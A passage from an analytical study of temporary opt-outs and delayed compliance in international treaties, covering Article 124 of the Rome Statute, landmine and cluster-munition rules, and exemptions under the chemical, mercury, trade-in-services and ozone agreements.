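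Ukraine had other reasons to join. It had promised to ratify in its association agreement with the European Union and in security agreements with Germany, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, none of which set a date. Membership also gave it a vote in the Assembly and the chance to nominate a judge. Without the opt-out, it would most likely have kept accepting the Court's jurisdiction as a non-member and ratified after the war. The clause therefore probably brought Ukraine in earlier, though how much earlier depends on how long the war lasts.

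Ukraine also joined partly because leaving would be difficult, which governments usually regard as a drawback. In talks in Istanbul in 2022, Russia reportedly demanded that Ukraine revoke its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and refrain from joining. Koval and Soldatenko argue that full membership makes such a demand much harder to meet, because of the notice period and because the Statute is now part of Ukrainian law. Ukraine's wish to be bound makes it more likely to stay after 2031, as does its hope of joining the European Union, since every member and nearly every candidate belongs to the Court.

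The model treats a state as a single decision-maker, which can be misleading, as in Ukraine's case. The justice and foreign ministries reportedly favoured ratification, while the armed forces feared it. The declaration only had to win over those who could block ratification, and it could do that even if it was legally weak. The Court may well decide that it still has full jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian soil. An opt-out that persuades soldiers they are safe from prosecution when they are not could cause a backlash later, perhaps just as the government has to decide whether to remain in the treaty.

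The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine ratifies Rome Statute but must address concerns over ICC jurisdiction* warned that Ukraine's declaration threatened the country's goodwill abroad and suggested a lack of confidence in the Court's fairness. The article also notes that Ukraine's bill appeared to accept the amendments on aggression without using the separate opt-out for that crime, leaving only the exemption Ukraine's army wanted.

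### The powers that stayed out

The three states that used the opt-out do not include the United States, Russia or China, the most powerful states outside the Court. The United States signed the Statute in December 2000 but announced in 2002 that it did not intend to join. Russia also signed in 2000 but announced in 2016 that it did not intend to join. China never signed. All three could have joined, and still could, with a seven-year exemption for war crimes.

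The offer has little value for Russia now, because the Court's warrant for Vladimir Putin concerns the alleged deportation of children in 2022, and a declaration covers only crimes committed after a state joins. China's objections at Rome went beyond war crimes and included the prosecutor's power to open investigations, which Article 124 does not affect.

The American case is a better test, because the United States had asked for something similar. Marler records that after the conference, the State Department said it had wanted to watch the Court at work for ten years, and only then let it try Americans for crimes against humanity or war crimes. The Court has now existed for more than 24 years, and the United States is further from joining than it was in 1998. Lack of time to observe the Court was evidently not the main obstacle. Observing the Court can also raise a state's estimate of the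 burden of joining, as probably happened when the Court's judges authorised an investigation in 2020 that covered American personnel in Afghanistan.

The condition for joining needs correcting in this case because it treats staying out as harmless, whereas American soldiers already risk prosecution for acts on members' territory. If k is the yearly harm from that risk, and a declaration removes the risk during the window, then joining is worthwhile when b + k is at least c × e^(−rT). This makes joining more attractive, but only if the declaration also blocks jurisdiction based on a host country's consent. However, a powerful state may be able to reduce k without joining, as the United States soon tried to do.

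In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the United Nations mission in Bosnia, raising the prospect that it would block other peacekeeping operations. On 12 July the Security Council responded with resolution 1422, which asked the International Criminal Court not to pursue personnel from states that had not joined the Court over their conduct in operations that the United Nations had set up or authorised. The Council relied on Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets it defer cases for twelve months at a time. The exemption ran for a year from 1 July 2002, and the Council said it intended to renew it each year "for as long as may be necessary".

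For a peacekeeper, the resolution's exemption was in some ways better than Article 124's. It covered every crime in the Statute, including genocide, and his government did not have to join the Court or cooperate with it. A French soldier in the same operation had an exemption for war crimes at most. The resolution therefore weakened one of the few reasons Article 124 gave the United States to join.

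The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003 with resolution 1487, by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In 2004, shortly after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and withdrew its draft. The exemption lapsed at the end of June. By then the United States was also signing agreements in which individual countries, eventually about a hundred, promised not to hand Americans over to the Court.

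These efforts were all aimed at lasting protection for people whose government had not joined the treaty. The seven-year delay did not provide this, because it was temporary and was for members.

In 2026 the United States went from limiting the Court's reach to trying to close it down. ABC News reported that the State Department said it would appeal to countries under American military protection as part of its campaign for withdrawals. President Trump urged the Court's members to leave it when he spoke at the United Nations in September. Only Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, heeded him there, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026).

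On 9 October the Treasury imposed sanctions on the Court itself, but licensed it to keep operating for 180 days while members respond to American concerns. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying, "America never joined the court. We don't need it. And we don't want it." Taken at face value, his words mean that b is zero or less, so no opt-out window would make membership worthwhile.

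ICC members have so far offered talks. On 7 December they unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven states to deal with non-members, as van den Berg (2026) reported in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*. They did not adopt American demands to limit the Court's power to investigate political or military leaders. The full US sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027.

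American pressure also reduces what existing members gain from belonging to the Court and can make it in their interest to leave. Ukraine, which needs both American and European support, could face that pressure just as its exemption runs out.

### What three declarations can show

Counting Burundi and the Philippines, which have left, 127 states have joined the Court. Three of them, or 2.4 per cent, made a declaration under Article 124. The others accepted the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes from their first day as members, so any fear of that jurisdiction did not stop them from joining. The low number of declarations also suggests that a freely available, temporary opt-out need not lead many states to claim exemptions.

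The clause directly brought in at most three states. Ukraine probably joined sooner because of it, France may have too, and Colombia would probably have joined at the same time without it. Syniuk doubts that the clause will attract anyone else, because states have had over two decades to watch the Court. That argument is persuasive for a state that wants to observe the Court first, but less so for a state at war, whose fears may ease when the fighting stops. Ukraine used the clause long after the Court had stopped being new.

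The clause may also have had an indirect effect that the count of three declarations does not measure. If the clause secured France's support in 1998, France's example could have encouraged other states to join without declarations of their own. The count also cannot identify governments that considered the offer and stayed out because seven years was too short or because the clause covered only war crimes.

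The evidence that states stay after their opt-outs expire is even weaker. Only France's and Colombia's have expired, and both states remained. If each had a 50% chance of leaving, both would still stay a quarter of the time. None of the states that have left the Court or begun to leave had made a declaration, but so few states have made one that this proves little.

Ukraine will be the next test. It would have to give notice by the end of 2030 to leave the treaty by the time its declaration expires.

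## Delayed compliance in weapons treaties

The United States, Russia and China have never used Article 124, so its record is weak evidence of whether a delay can bring a major military power into a treaty. Treaties on landmines and cluster munitions provide better evidence. China and Russia both used a clause that let them put off new rules on mines for up to nine years. The United States later asked for a nine-year delay before a complete ban on mines would bind it, but the other governments refused.

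### The nine-year deferral for older mines

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 revision of the mine rules attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, lets states defer compliance. The protocol allows armies to keep using anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but regulates their construction and placement.

The protocol's Technical Annex is reprinted in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the Geneva demining centre GICHD. Every mine must give a detector a signal as strong as eight grams of iron, because clearance teams can easily miss plastic mines. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and hand-laid mines outside fenced and guarded areas, must also destroy themselves. No more than one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one mine in a thousand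 still works after 120 days.

A state that "cannot immediately comply" with the detectability and self-destruction rules may declare, when it consents to the protocol, that it will defer them for "a period not to exceed 9 years from the entry into force" of the protocol. This declaration is much like Article 124's, but it covers only older mines. A state cannot defer the detectability rule for mines made after 1 January 1997, or the self-destruction rules for mines made after the protocol entered into force.

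A declaring state also has duties during the deferral. It must use non-compliant mines as little as is "feasible", which gives its military considerable discretion. A stricter rule requires hand-laid mines outside guarded areas to have at least the backup, and scattered mines to have either the backup or the self-destruct mechanism. The ban on transferring prohibited mines also applies during the deferral, so the state cannot sell its old stock abroad. It can ask other parties for technical help to shorten the delay. Article 124 contains neither comparable duties nor a comparable provision for help.

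Many governments that adopted the protocol disliked the deferral. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), the European Union had wanted no deferral, or a much shorter one. Canada called the period too long but accepted it to get every state to agree that mines must be detectable. New Zealand saw no reason why soldiers could not attach a piece of metal to an old mine before laying it. Mexico complained that the clause legitimised millions of stockpiled mines for at least a decade. But the conference worked by consensus, so any state that wanted more time could have blocked the text.

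The comparison with the Rome Statute is limited because neither the protocol nor its parent convention forbids reservations. Canada and South Korea reserved the right to use a few prohibited mines for training, and the United States reserved the right to destroy an enemy's food stocks with hand-placed explosive devices. A government that wanted more than nine years to comply could have tried a reservation, although one that permanently exempted its old mines might have been incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose. None of the governments that deferred compliance tried this. They accepted the time limit even though they might have been able to join without it.

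### One closing date for every state

The nine years ran from the protocol's entry into force on 3 December 1998, so they ended on 3 December 2007 for every state. Under Article 124, by contrast, each new member of the Court gets a full seven years. The fixed date gave governments a reason to join the protocol early, since each year they waited shortened their deferral by a year. It also ended the option without an amendment, so a state that joins the protocol today cannot defer anything, while a state that joins the Court can still use Article 124.

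The wording still confused people. Human Rights Watch (2006) named only China and Pakistan as states with deadlines in December 2007. A month before that deadline, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for confirmation that it applied to all states, and the chair of the parties' annual conference confirmed that it did. If the period had run separately for each state, Russia's would have lasted until September 2014.

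The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* contains the declarations. The table shows them alongside what each government told the annual conference on 6 November 2007.

| State | Bound from | Rules deferred for older mines | Time until 3 December 2007 | Position in November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 May 1999 | Detectability and self-destruction | 8 years 7 months | Its mines would comply by the deadline |
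| Pakistan | 9 September 1999 | Detectability and self-destruction | 8 years 3 months | It had made all the necessary changes |
| Ukraine | 15 June 2000 | Self-destruction | 7 years 6 months | No statement on the deferral |
| Belarus | 2 September 2004 | Self-destruction, for hand-laid mines | 3 years 3 months | It no longer used non-compliant mines |
| Russia | 2 September 2005 | Detectability and self-destruction | 2 years 3 months | Its measures were nearing completion |

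Latvia also deferred the detectability rule, although the Dutch database lists no Latvian declaration. It told the other parties that its deferral would end on 19 July 2007, a few months before the nine-year limit. Hungary announced when it ratified that it would not use the nine-year deferral.

### What happened when the nine years ended

The deferring states gave little detail about their progress. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010), which covers the 2007 conference, China said that its army had begun to modify stockpiled mines and would meet the deadline. After the chair asked deferring states for an update, a second Chinese delegate said that the mines were now assured of complying in time. Ukraine had endorsed a European Union statement encouraging deferring states to report their progress, but its own speech did not mention the subject. Goose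 (2007) spoke for Human Rights Watch in *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference* and found only Pakistan's answer clear, though it was one sentence long.

China had the largest task. Landmine Monitor (2008), the yearly report of the campaign to ban mines, put the Chinese stockpile at about 110 million mines. China reported destroying more than 50 tons of old mines and other munitions in the eleven months to August 2007. Even if these were all mines weighing only 100 grams each, they would number about half a million, less than half a per cent of the stockpile. Compliance therefore depended almost entirely on modifying the remaining mines or not using them, and China gave few details. A year after the deadline, Cheng (2008), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Cheng Jingye, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, said the army was still destroying mines that did not meet the requirements.

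That admission does not show a breach, because the protocol restricts the use and transfer of mines but lets a state store non-compliant ones indefinitely. To prove a violation, someone would have to establish which mines soldiers had laid and when.

Russia's compliance is harder to judge. By August 2008 it had not announced that it had finished the work, according to Landmine Monitor. In 2009 it reported that it had adopted technical standards for its mines and was still disposing of obsolete ones. According to Landmine Monitor's *Russian Federation*, it has maintained that its use of mines complies fully with the protocol. It also kept designing new mines, including the self-destructing POM-3. The rule may have influenced Russian engineers in that respect, but it did not lead Russia to give up mines. Mine Action Review's *Russia Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) still called on Russia to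 stop using them, including in Ukraine.

Belarus and Ukraine had meanwhile joined the stricter Mine Ban Treaty, which required them to destroy their stockpiles. Belarus missed its March 2008 deadline with 3.37 million mines left, and Ukraine, which had 6.45 million to destroy, missed its June 2010 deadline. Evidently, neither country had used its extra time under the protocol to deal with its old mines.

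Hiznay (2008), in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties*, complained that the deferral deadline had passed with little transparency and no inquiries from other parties. The protocol requires yearly reports on steps taken to meet the technical rules, but only 46 of the 88 parties had sent one by the 2007 conference. It has no inspectors, although the European Union had asked for binding verification in 1996. The deferral legally ended on time, but whether the governments concerned were complying in the minefields by then is largely a matter of trust.

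### Whether the deferral brought China and Russia in

China, Russia and Pakistan all joined the protocol but deferred compliance. Together they held about 140 million of the world's estimated 176 million anti-personnel mines in 2008.

How much the deferral encouraged states to join the protocol is less certain. By November 2008, ten parties to the protocol had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty and so were bound only by the protocol's limits on anti-personnel mines. Seven of them, including the United States, India, Israel and South Korea, had joined the protocol without deferring anything, so they seem to have found its rules acceptable without a delay. Russia joined when little more than two years of the deferral period remained, which suggests that the delay was not its main reason for joining either.

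China is the strongest example in favor of the clause. It gave its consent a month before the protocol entered into force, obtained all but five months of the nine-year deferral, and had more old mines to modify or discard than any other country. China could also have blocked the text in 1996, so the deferral may have mattered most as the concession that secured any detectability rules at all. That concession also led governments disappointed by the protocol, headed by Canada, to begin separate talks on a complete ban.

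### The American request at Oslo

The Mine Ban Treaty, concluded in Oslo in September 1997, forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It gives each party four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten to clear its minefields, but the ban on use binds a new party from the first day. Article 19 forbids reservations.

The United States announced only on 18 August that it would join the Ottawa Process. Leklem reported in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that it wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula and a new definition of a mine. The new definition would have exempted American anti-tank systems that include anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from disarming them. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of the American position, lists five U.S. demands, including an optional nine-year delay and an opt-out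 clause. It says the negotiators presented them as a single package.

Accounts of the Korean demand differ. The Institute for Policy Studies describes a geographic exception separate from the nine-year delay, while RFE/RL (1997) reported on 17 September that the United States wanted to keep mines in Korea for nine years. President Clinton's account fits RFE/RL's report. In his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), he ordered the Pentagon to have alternatives for Korea ready by 2006 and said his negotiators had sought the same period. By the end, then, the United States was asking for something close to a temporary opt-out, though it still wanted a permanent exemption for its anti-tank systems.

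The Spokesman-Review calculated that the nine-year delay, added to the ten years the treaty allowed, could have postponed full compliance by 19 years. That figure applies only to clearing minefields. If the delay had applied to the whole treaty, American forces could have laid mines for nine years and kept stockpiles for 13.

The American delegation obtained a 24-hour pause to look for support and found none. Its chief, Eric Newsom, announced the failure on 17 September. Delegates approved the draft, and Clinton said the same day that he would not sign it. An organiser of the American campaign for the treaty said he was fairly convinced that the administration had known its terms were unacceptable.

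In Geneva in 1996, states that wanted more time to comply could veto the protocol. The Oslo conference had less reason to grant Washington a delay, because it could adopt its text by a two-thirds majority and most of the governments present had already committed themselves to a ban. Clinton pointed out that the major producers had stayed away. Concessions to Washington would have brought in only the United States, while offering every other party the same nine-year delay.

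The United States has not joined the treaty. The George W. Bush administration dropped the goal of joining in 2004. In 2014 the Obama administration agreed to follow the treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center. The first Trump administration lifted those limits in 2020. The Biden administration restored them in 2022 but approved mines for Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly ordered the limits lifted again.

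The United States would probably have stayed out of the treaty even if the conference had granted it a nine-year delay. Clinton's deadline for Korea passed in 2006, and eight years later a president sympathetic to the treaty still wanted an exception there. Clinton also told reporters that he could never give up the anti-tank systems, given the combat he expected over the next 20 to 30 years, so a delay alone would not have met his demands.

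A deferral with a binding date might have made the Pentagon look harder for alternatives than a presidential order did. But the Senate would first have had to approve the treaty, and the United States could have left when the nine years ran out. The ban influenced American conduct to some extent even without American membership, and by 2008 the United States had largely stopped producing and exporting anti-personnel mines.

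### The transition refused at Dublin

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. At the final negotiations on a treaty banning them, held in Dublin in May 2008, some participants wanted a transition period of several years during which they could keep using the weapons. Landmine Monitor reports that the other participants defeated the idea, but it does not name the states that wanted the period or give its exact length. All 107 participating states then adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

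Every participant that had asked for a transition period accepted a text without one. Adopting a text does not commit a state to ratify it, but this suggests that at least some of the requests were bargaining positions rather than conditions for agreement. The United States, Russia and China did not take part in the Dublin negotiations and have not joined, so the refusal to include a transition period does not show how much a delay might have mattered to them.

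The Convention on Cluster Munitions gives its parties eight years to destroy their stockpiles. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, it distinguishes between stopping the use of a weapon, which a government can order in a day, and disposing of millions of them, which takes money and factories. The 1996 protocol on landmines allowed time for both.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Their parliaments backed withdrawal by wide margins; Poland's lower house voted for it by 413 to 15, according to the Ukrainian news site prm.ua. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and all five had left by the end of February 2026.

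Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the treaty, if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other parties objected.

A temporary opt-out like the one in Article 124 would probably not have kept any of these states in the treaty. The table shows when each state's opt-out would have ended if the treaty had let new parties keep using mines for nine years after joining.

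| State | Treaty in force for it from | End of a nine-year opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | November 2003 | October 2012 |
| Estonia | November 2004 | October 2013 |
| Latvia | January 2006 | December 2014 |
| Ukraine | June 2006 | May 2015 |
| Finland | July 2012 | June 2021 |
| Poland | June 2013 | May 2022 |

Only Poland's delay would still have been running when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and it would have lapsed three months later. These governments changed their minds because the danger grew after they joined, not because they had needed time to adjust, and a clause that a state can use only on joining cannot help with that. Finland had in effect already delayed compliance by staying out of the treaty until more than twelve years after it entered into force.

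An escape clause available during membership would have suited them better. It might have let Finland lay mines on its border while still having to help victims and report on its stocks, duties that ended when it withdrew. But it would also have allowed mines just when armies want them. Article 20 was meant to prevent that by keeping a state at war bound until the war ended. A fixed time limit would also have suited Finland badly, because it will still border Russia in nine years.

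All six states have left the stricter treaty or tried to suspend it, but they remain parties to the weaker one, Amended Protocol II. If they lay mines again, the mines must be detectable and, outside guarded areas, must self-destruct. No state can defer these rules any longer.

### Participation, strictness and compliance

| Treaty | Request for delay | Major military powers | What the rule demands | Record afterwards |
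|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | Granted, to December 2007 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the United States all joined | Safer mines, with use still lawful | China and Pakistan declared compliance; Russia reported progress; no inspections |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Refused in 1997 | None of the five joined | No anti-personnel mines at all | No recorded use by any party in the year to May 2008; some missed stockpile deadlines; five withdrawals from 2025 |
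| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Refused in 2008 | None of the five joined | No cluster munitions at all | No deferral to expire |

The pattern makes delay look more attractive than it was. The protocol that allowed delayed compliance also demanded much less than the bans, so either feature could explain its better participation. The United States and India joined the protocol without deferring compliance and then stayed out of both bans, so the strictness of the rules probably explains more than the timing.

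The refusals also did less harm than the table suggests. By 2008 the Mine Ban Treaty had 156 parties, which had destroyed more than 42 million mines. A treaty can achieve that much without the largest powers when each state that gives up its mines makes its own territory safer. Where the danger comes mainly from a few states, wide membership among the rest is a poor substitute, and the case for offering those few a delay in return for joining is stronger.

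The protocol's record is evidence against relying on a deadline alone to secure compliance. Even though states that deferred had interim duties and reported yearly, nobody outside the governments concerned could confirm that the old mines were out of use. The Court can at least begin hearing war crimes cases when an Article 124 declaration ends, without waiting for the state to report that it is ready.

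## Extensions and the problem of exemptions that do not expire

Negotiators who allow a delay must also decide whether a government can ask for more time. Article 124 rules out renewal, and the deferral for older landmines ended on the same date for every state. Renewal rules vary much more in agreements on toxic chemicals, mercury, trade in services and the ozone layer. Most exemptions from the chemical and mercury bans that have reached their end dates have lapsed, but some exemptions that governments listed for trade in services in 1994 were still in use more than twenty years later.

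### Chemicals: exemptions end unless the parties extend them

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, concluded in 2001, bans or restricts chemicals that break down slowly and build up in animals and people. Article 27 forbids reservations, but the parties let certain uses of many of the chemicals continue for a few years. A government claims one of these "specific exemptions" by writing to the secretariat, which enters it in a public register with an end date. Article 4 sets out the system, and the *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* adds the timetable for extensions.

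A state can get an exemption easily because Article 4 requires only a notification. Iran's entry for one group of flame retardants lists the reason as "Country data not yet established". Keeping it is harder, because an exemption expires five years after the rules on that chemical enter into force, unless the state chose an earlier date or the parties extend it. A state that wants an extension must submit a report, at least 12 months before the last conference that precedes the expiry date, justifying its continuing need. Other governments can then submit information, the secretariat reviews the alternatives to the chemical, and the conference decides.

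An extension can last up to five years, and Article 4 does not limit how many a state may have. But once no party has an exemption registered for a particular use, Article 4 bars new registrations for that use.

The flame retardant HBCD, which manufacturers added to polystyrene building insulation, is an example of the full exemption cycle. Seven parties registered exemptions, and most said they needed time to switch to alternatives. The amounts and dates come from the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*.

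| Party | Amount reported | Exemption ended |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 13,000 tons a year | 21 August 2017 |
| Brazil | About 100 tons | 26 November 2019 |
| Czechia | About 500 tons | 26 November 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,125 tons | 26 November 2019 |
| Türkiye | Not known | 26 November 2019 |
| South Korea | 1,536 tons | 27 October 2020 |
| China | Not known | 26 December 2021 |

None of the seven asked for an extension. The register now lists no exemptions for HBCD, so no party can claim a new one. The European Union and China had both set their end dates in domestic rules well in advance. The EU's date came from an existing authorisation under its chemicals law, and China announced in December 2016 that it would end production, use and trade five years later.

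The five-year period began for each party when the ban took effect for that party. This was November 2014 for most of them but December 2016 for China, so China's exemption ended two years after Brazil's. A government can gain time under such a rule by accepting the ban late.

The register records what governments may do and what they say they have done, so it does not prove that every factory stopped. But the legal permission for HBCD ended on time, as earlier exemptions had. Those that dated from the start of the convention closed on 17 May 2009, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*. They included China's exemption for chlordane, a termite poison that six Chinese companies were producing at about 500 tons a year when China registered.

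Only South Korea has ever used the extension procedure, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. In May 2024, it asked to keep using fire-fighting foams that contain two banned chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. It had already prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of these foams but still had stockpiles, according to an EU text on EU Monitor. South Korea revised its requests that December, and in 2025 the parties gave it four more years, until 2 June 2030.

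The five-year limit is weaker than this record suggests, because the parties can write a longer period into the rules for a particular chemical. They did so for spare parts containing the flame retardant decaBDE. China's entry in the Stockholm Convention's register allows production for older vehicles until 2036 at the latest, and for aircraft until they leave service.

The parties can also add an exemption after a chemical has been listed. In 2025 they reopened the rules on UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, to allow its use in aircraft sealant tape and adhesives. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that they had never done this before and that many delegates insisted it could not set a precedent. A government that misses its chance to register, or needs longer than five years, can therefore still get an exemption if it persuades the other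 parties to change the list.

### Mercury: one extension and a ten-year ceiling

Article 32 of the Minamata Convention on Mercury, concluded in 2013, also forbids reservations. The convention sets dates after which parties may no longer make, import or export products such as mercury thermometers, switches and certain fluorescent lamps. Under Article 6, a state can register an exemption from a phase-out date when it joins if it explains why it needs one. The exemption ends five years after the phase-out date, but the parties can extend it once for each product and phase-out date, by up to five years. No exemption can remain in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date.

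The exemption period runs from the phase-out date, so a state that joins late gains no extra time. The convention also limits growth in the exempt activity. Even with an exemption, a party cannot allow mercury in the listed industrial processes at a plant that did not exist when the convention entered into force for that party. The landmine deferral similarly covered only older mines.

In August 2025 the convention had 152 parties, according to a status document from the Minamata Convention (2025). Fourteen of them, or 9 per cent, had registered exemptions. The secretariat's note *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (Minamata Convention, 2025) lists them and reports that none had given up an exemption early. Thirteen had exemptions for products, all due to end in 2025. The fourteenth, the United States, had an exemption only for plants that use mercury to make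 chlorine and caustic soda, and it lasts until 2030.

Ten of the thirteen parties let their product exemptions lapse, among them China, which had kept the right to make mercury thermometers and blood-pressure gauges. Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for five more years. No party had made such a request before, and the parties argued about it when they met in Geneva in November 2025.

Bangladesh had a weak case under the criteria in Article 6 of the Minamata Convention. The conference must consider a report on what the state has done to end its need for the exemption, the availability of alternatives, and plans for storing mercury and disposing of the waste. In the convention's *Request to extend the exemptions pursuant to paragraph 6 of article 6* (2025), Bangladesh explained that it had applied unsuccessfully to the convention's assistance programme for money. It said it had not researched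 the alternatives because it could not afford to, and that it had too little data on its stocks and waste. India said it needed more time for rural and remote regions, and Thailand said it had to build up its capacity to replace the products.

The African Group argued that the requests did not meet the criteria, and wanted the convention's compliance committee to handle the three countries. Switzerland and Uruguay agreed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 November 2025* (2025). IPEN, a network of environmental groups, objected that governments had already had plenty of time and that some of those making the requests had received money for the phase-out. The conference president told the three governments to look for a consensus.

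Over the next few days, Bangladesh and India scaled back their requests. Bangladesh had originally asked to keep nine groups of products, including skin-lightening creams, and for most of them it wanted to manufacture and export as well as import. The Minamata Convention's register now lists four groups for Bangladesh, for import only, and the exemptions for two of them end in 2027 and 2028. India had asked for six groups and received four. Thailand received all six it requested. The parties approved the extensions without further discussion in the convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025).

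The objectors could probably have stopped the extensions. The parties have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance (Ripley, Laurens and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Sixth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*), so in practice an extension needs consensus. The African Group did obtain a procedure for future requests. Under the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025), a government should apply at least two months before the conference, and preferably six, with the required information for each product. That still allows much less time for scrutiny than the Stockholm Convention's twelve months.

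The extensions may also let other states register for exemptions again. According to Decision MC-6/7, nobody can now register for an exemption from the 2020 phase-out dates. But Article 6(8) allows new registrations for a product as long as some party has an extension for it. On that wording, a state that joined now could claim an exemption for mercury switches until 2030, because Thailand and India still have extensions for them.

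The ten-year ceiling does not apply when a government entirely rejects the addition of a product to the lists. Article 27 allows a party to reject an amendment to the lists by notifying the depositary within a year, and a rejection has no end date. China rejected the 2023 amendments, then withdrew its rejection on 2 March 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*. The convention did not require China to withdraw its rejection.

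### Trade in services: ten years "in principle"

The General Agreement on Trade in Services took effect in January 1995 as one of the founding agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It obliges each member to treat service companies from all other members equally, a rule called most-favoured-nation treatment. WTO rules permit reservations to the agreement only to the extent that its text allows.

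Governments were not ready to drop all their existing preferences (Mattoo 1999, *MFN and the GATS*). Many, for example, had film treaties that subsidized co-productions with particular countries. An annex to the GATS therefore let each member list exemptions from equal treatment once, either when the agreement took effect or when the member joined later. A member that wants a new exemption today needs a waiver from the others (CAREC, *General Agreement on Trade in Services*).

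Paragraph 6 of the annex reads, "In principle, such exemptions should not exceed a period of 10 years." Both "in principle" and "should" weaken the limit. Paragraph 5 weakens it further, because it ends an exemption on the date the member wrote into its own list, and many members wrote "indefinite".

The WTO's Council for Trade in Services reviews exemptions that last more than five years. It examines whether the conditions that created the need for an exemption still exist and sets the date of the next review, but the annex does not authorise it to end the exemption. Even if it did, a member could block a decision against itself, since WTO bodies normally decide by consensus. The annex also makes exemptions a subject for later trade negotiations, but the Doha round, which began in 2001, never produced a general agreement on services.

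Roughly 90 members have listed close to 500 exemptions. There is no known official count of how many have outlasted the ten years, which ran out for the founding members at the start of 2005, but the council continues to review those that remain. It began its third review in 2010, according to the WTO's *Trade in services* (2011), and members were still reviewing exemptions in October 2022. When Britain prepared to leave the European Union, the UK government (2018) based its own list on the EU's list of April 1994, which it described as the authentic text of Britain's current exemptions.

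Adlung and Carzaniga (2009), in *MFN Exemptions Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services*, call the rules on these exemptions "relatively soft" and ask in their subtitle whether the exemptions are "striving for immortality". A government that listed a preference for one country's companies in 1994 can continue it without the other members' approval, which it would need to introduce the same preference now.

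The words "in principle" may reflect governments' intention to keep their exemptions as much as they explain why the exemptions have lasted. Governments that meant to keep their preferences permanently had good reason to insist on this wording, and a firm limit might have led them to demand wider exceptions or hold up the agreement. A chemical company can usually find another flame retardant within five years, but a government that subsidises films in its own language is not looking for a substitute.

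### The ozone layer: a delay with money attached

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its Article 18 forbids reservations. Article 5 gives a developing country ten extra years to comply if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. A qualifying government does not have to justify the delay, but it cannot extend it on its own.

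China and India qualified but stayed out at first. In June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

This sequence is some of the best evidence on what a delay can achieve by itself. The ten-year delay had been available since 1987, and neither country had taken it. The money and the promises about access to technology probably made the difference. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members also gave both countries a reason to join, since they hoped to export refrigerators and other goods that used the chemicals.

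Developing countries then had to phase out CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals. They had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. Rich countries had to stop by 1996. The gap between the deadlines had grown from ten years to fourteen because the parties brought forward the deadline for rich countries but not the one for developing countries.

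Except for supplies for asthma inhalers, China stopped making CFCs in July 2007 and India in August 2008, both well ahead of the deadline. The fund had agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their production, in instalments that depended on verified cuts each year. This schedule spread the burden over several years and meant that either government would lose money if it fell behind.

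Global emissions of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, began to rise after 2012. Scientists measuring the air in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where some companies had evidently broken the ban. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again after 2018. Scientists could detect this breach from abroad, but nobody outside the governments concerned could check whether old landmines were out of use.

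The link with funding also gives developing countries a way to ask for leniency. A country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the parties then decide what to do. Until they decide, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it. The country has to make its case to the other parties, and its duties continue unless they decide otherwise.

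Countries that get extra time to cut one chemical can get extra time again for the next. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol added HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and gave developing countries a new timetable. Rich countries had to start cutting their use in 2019, China had to freeze its use in 2024, and India has until 2028 to do so.

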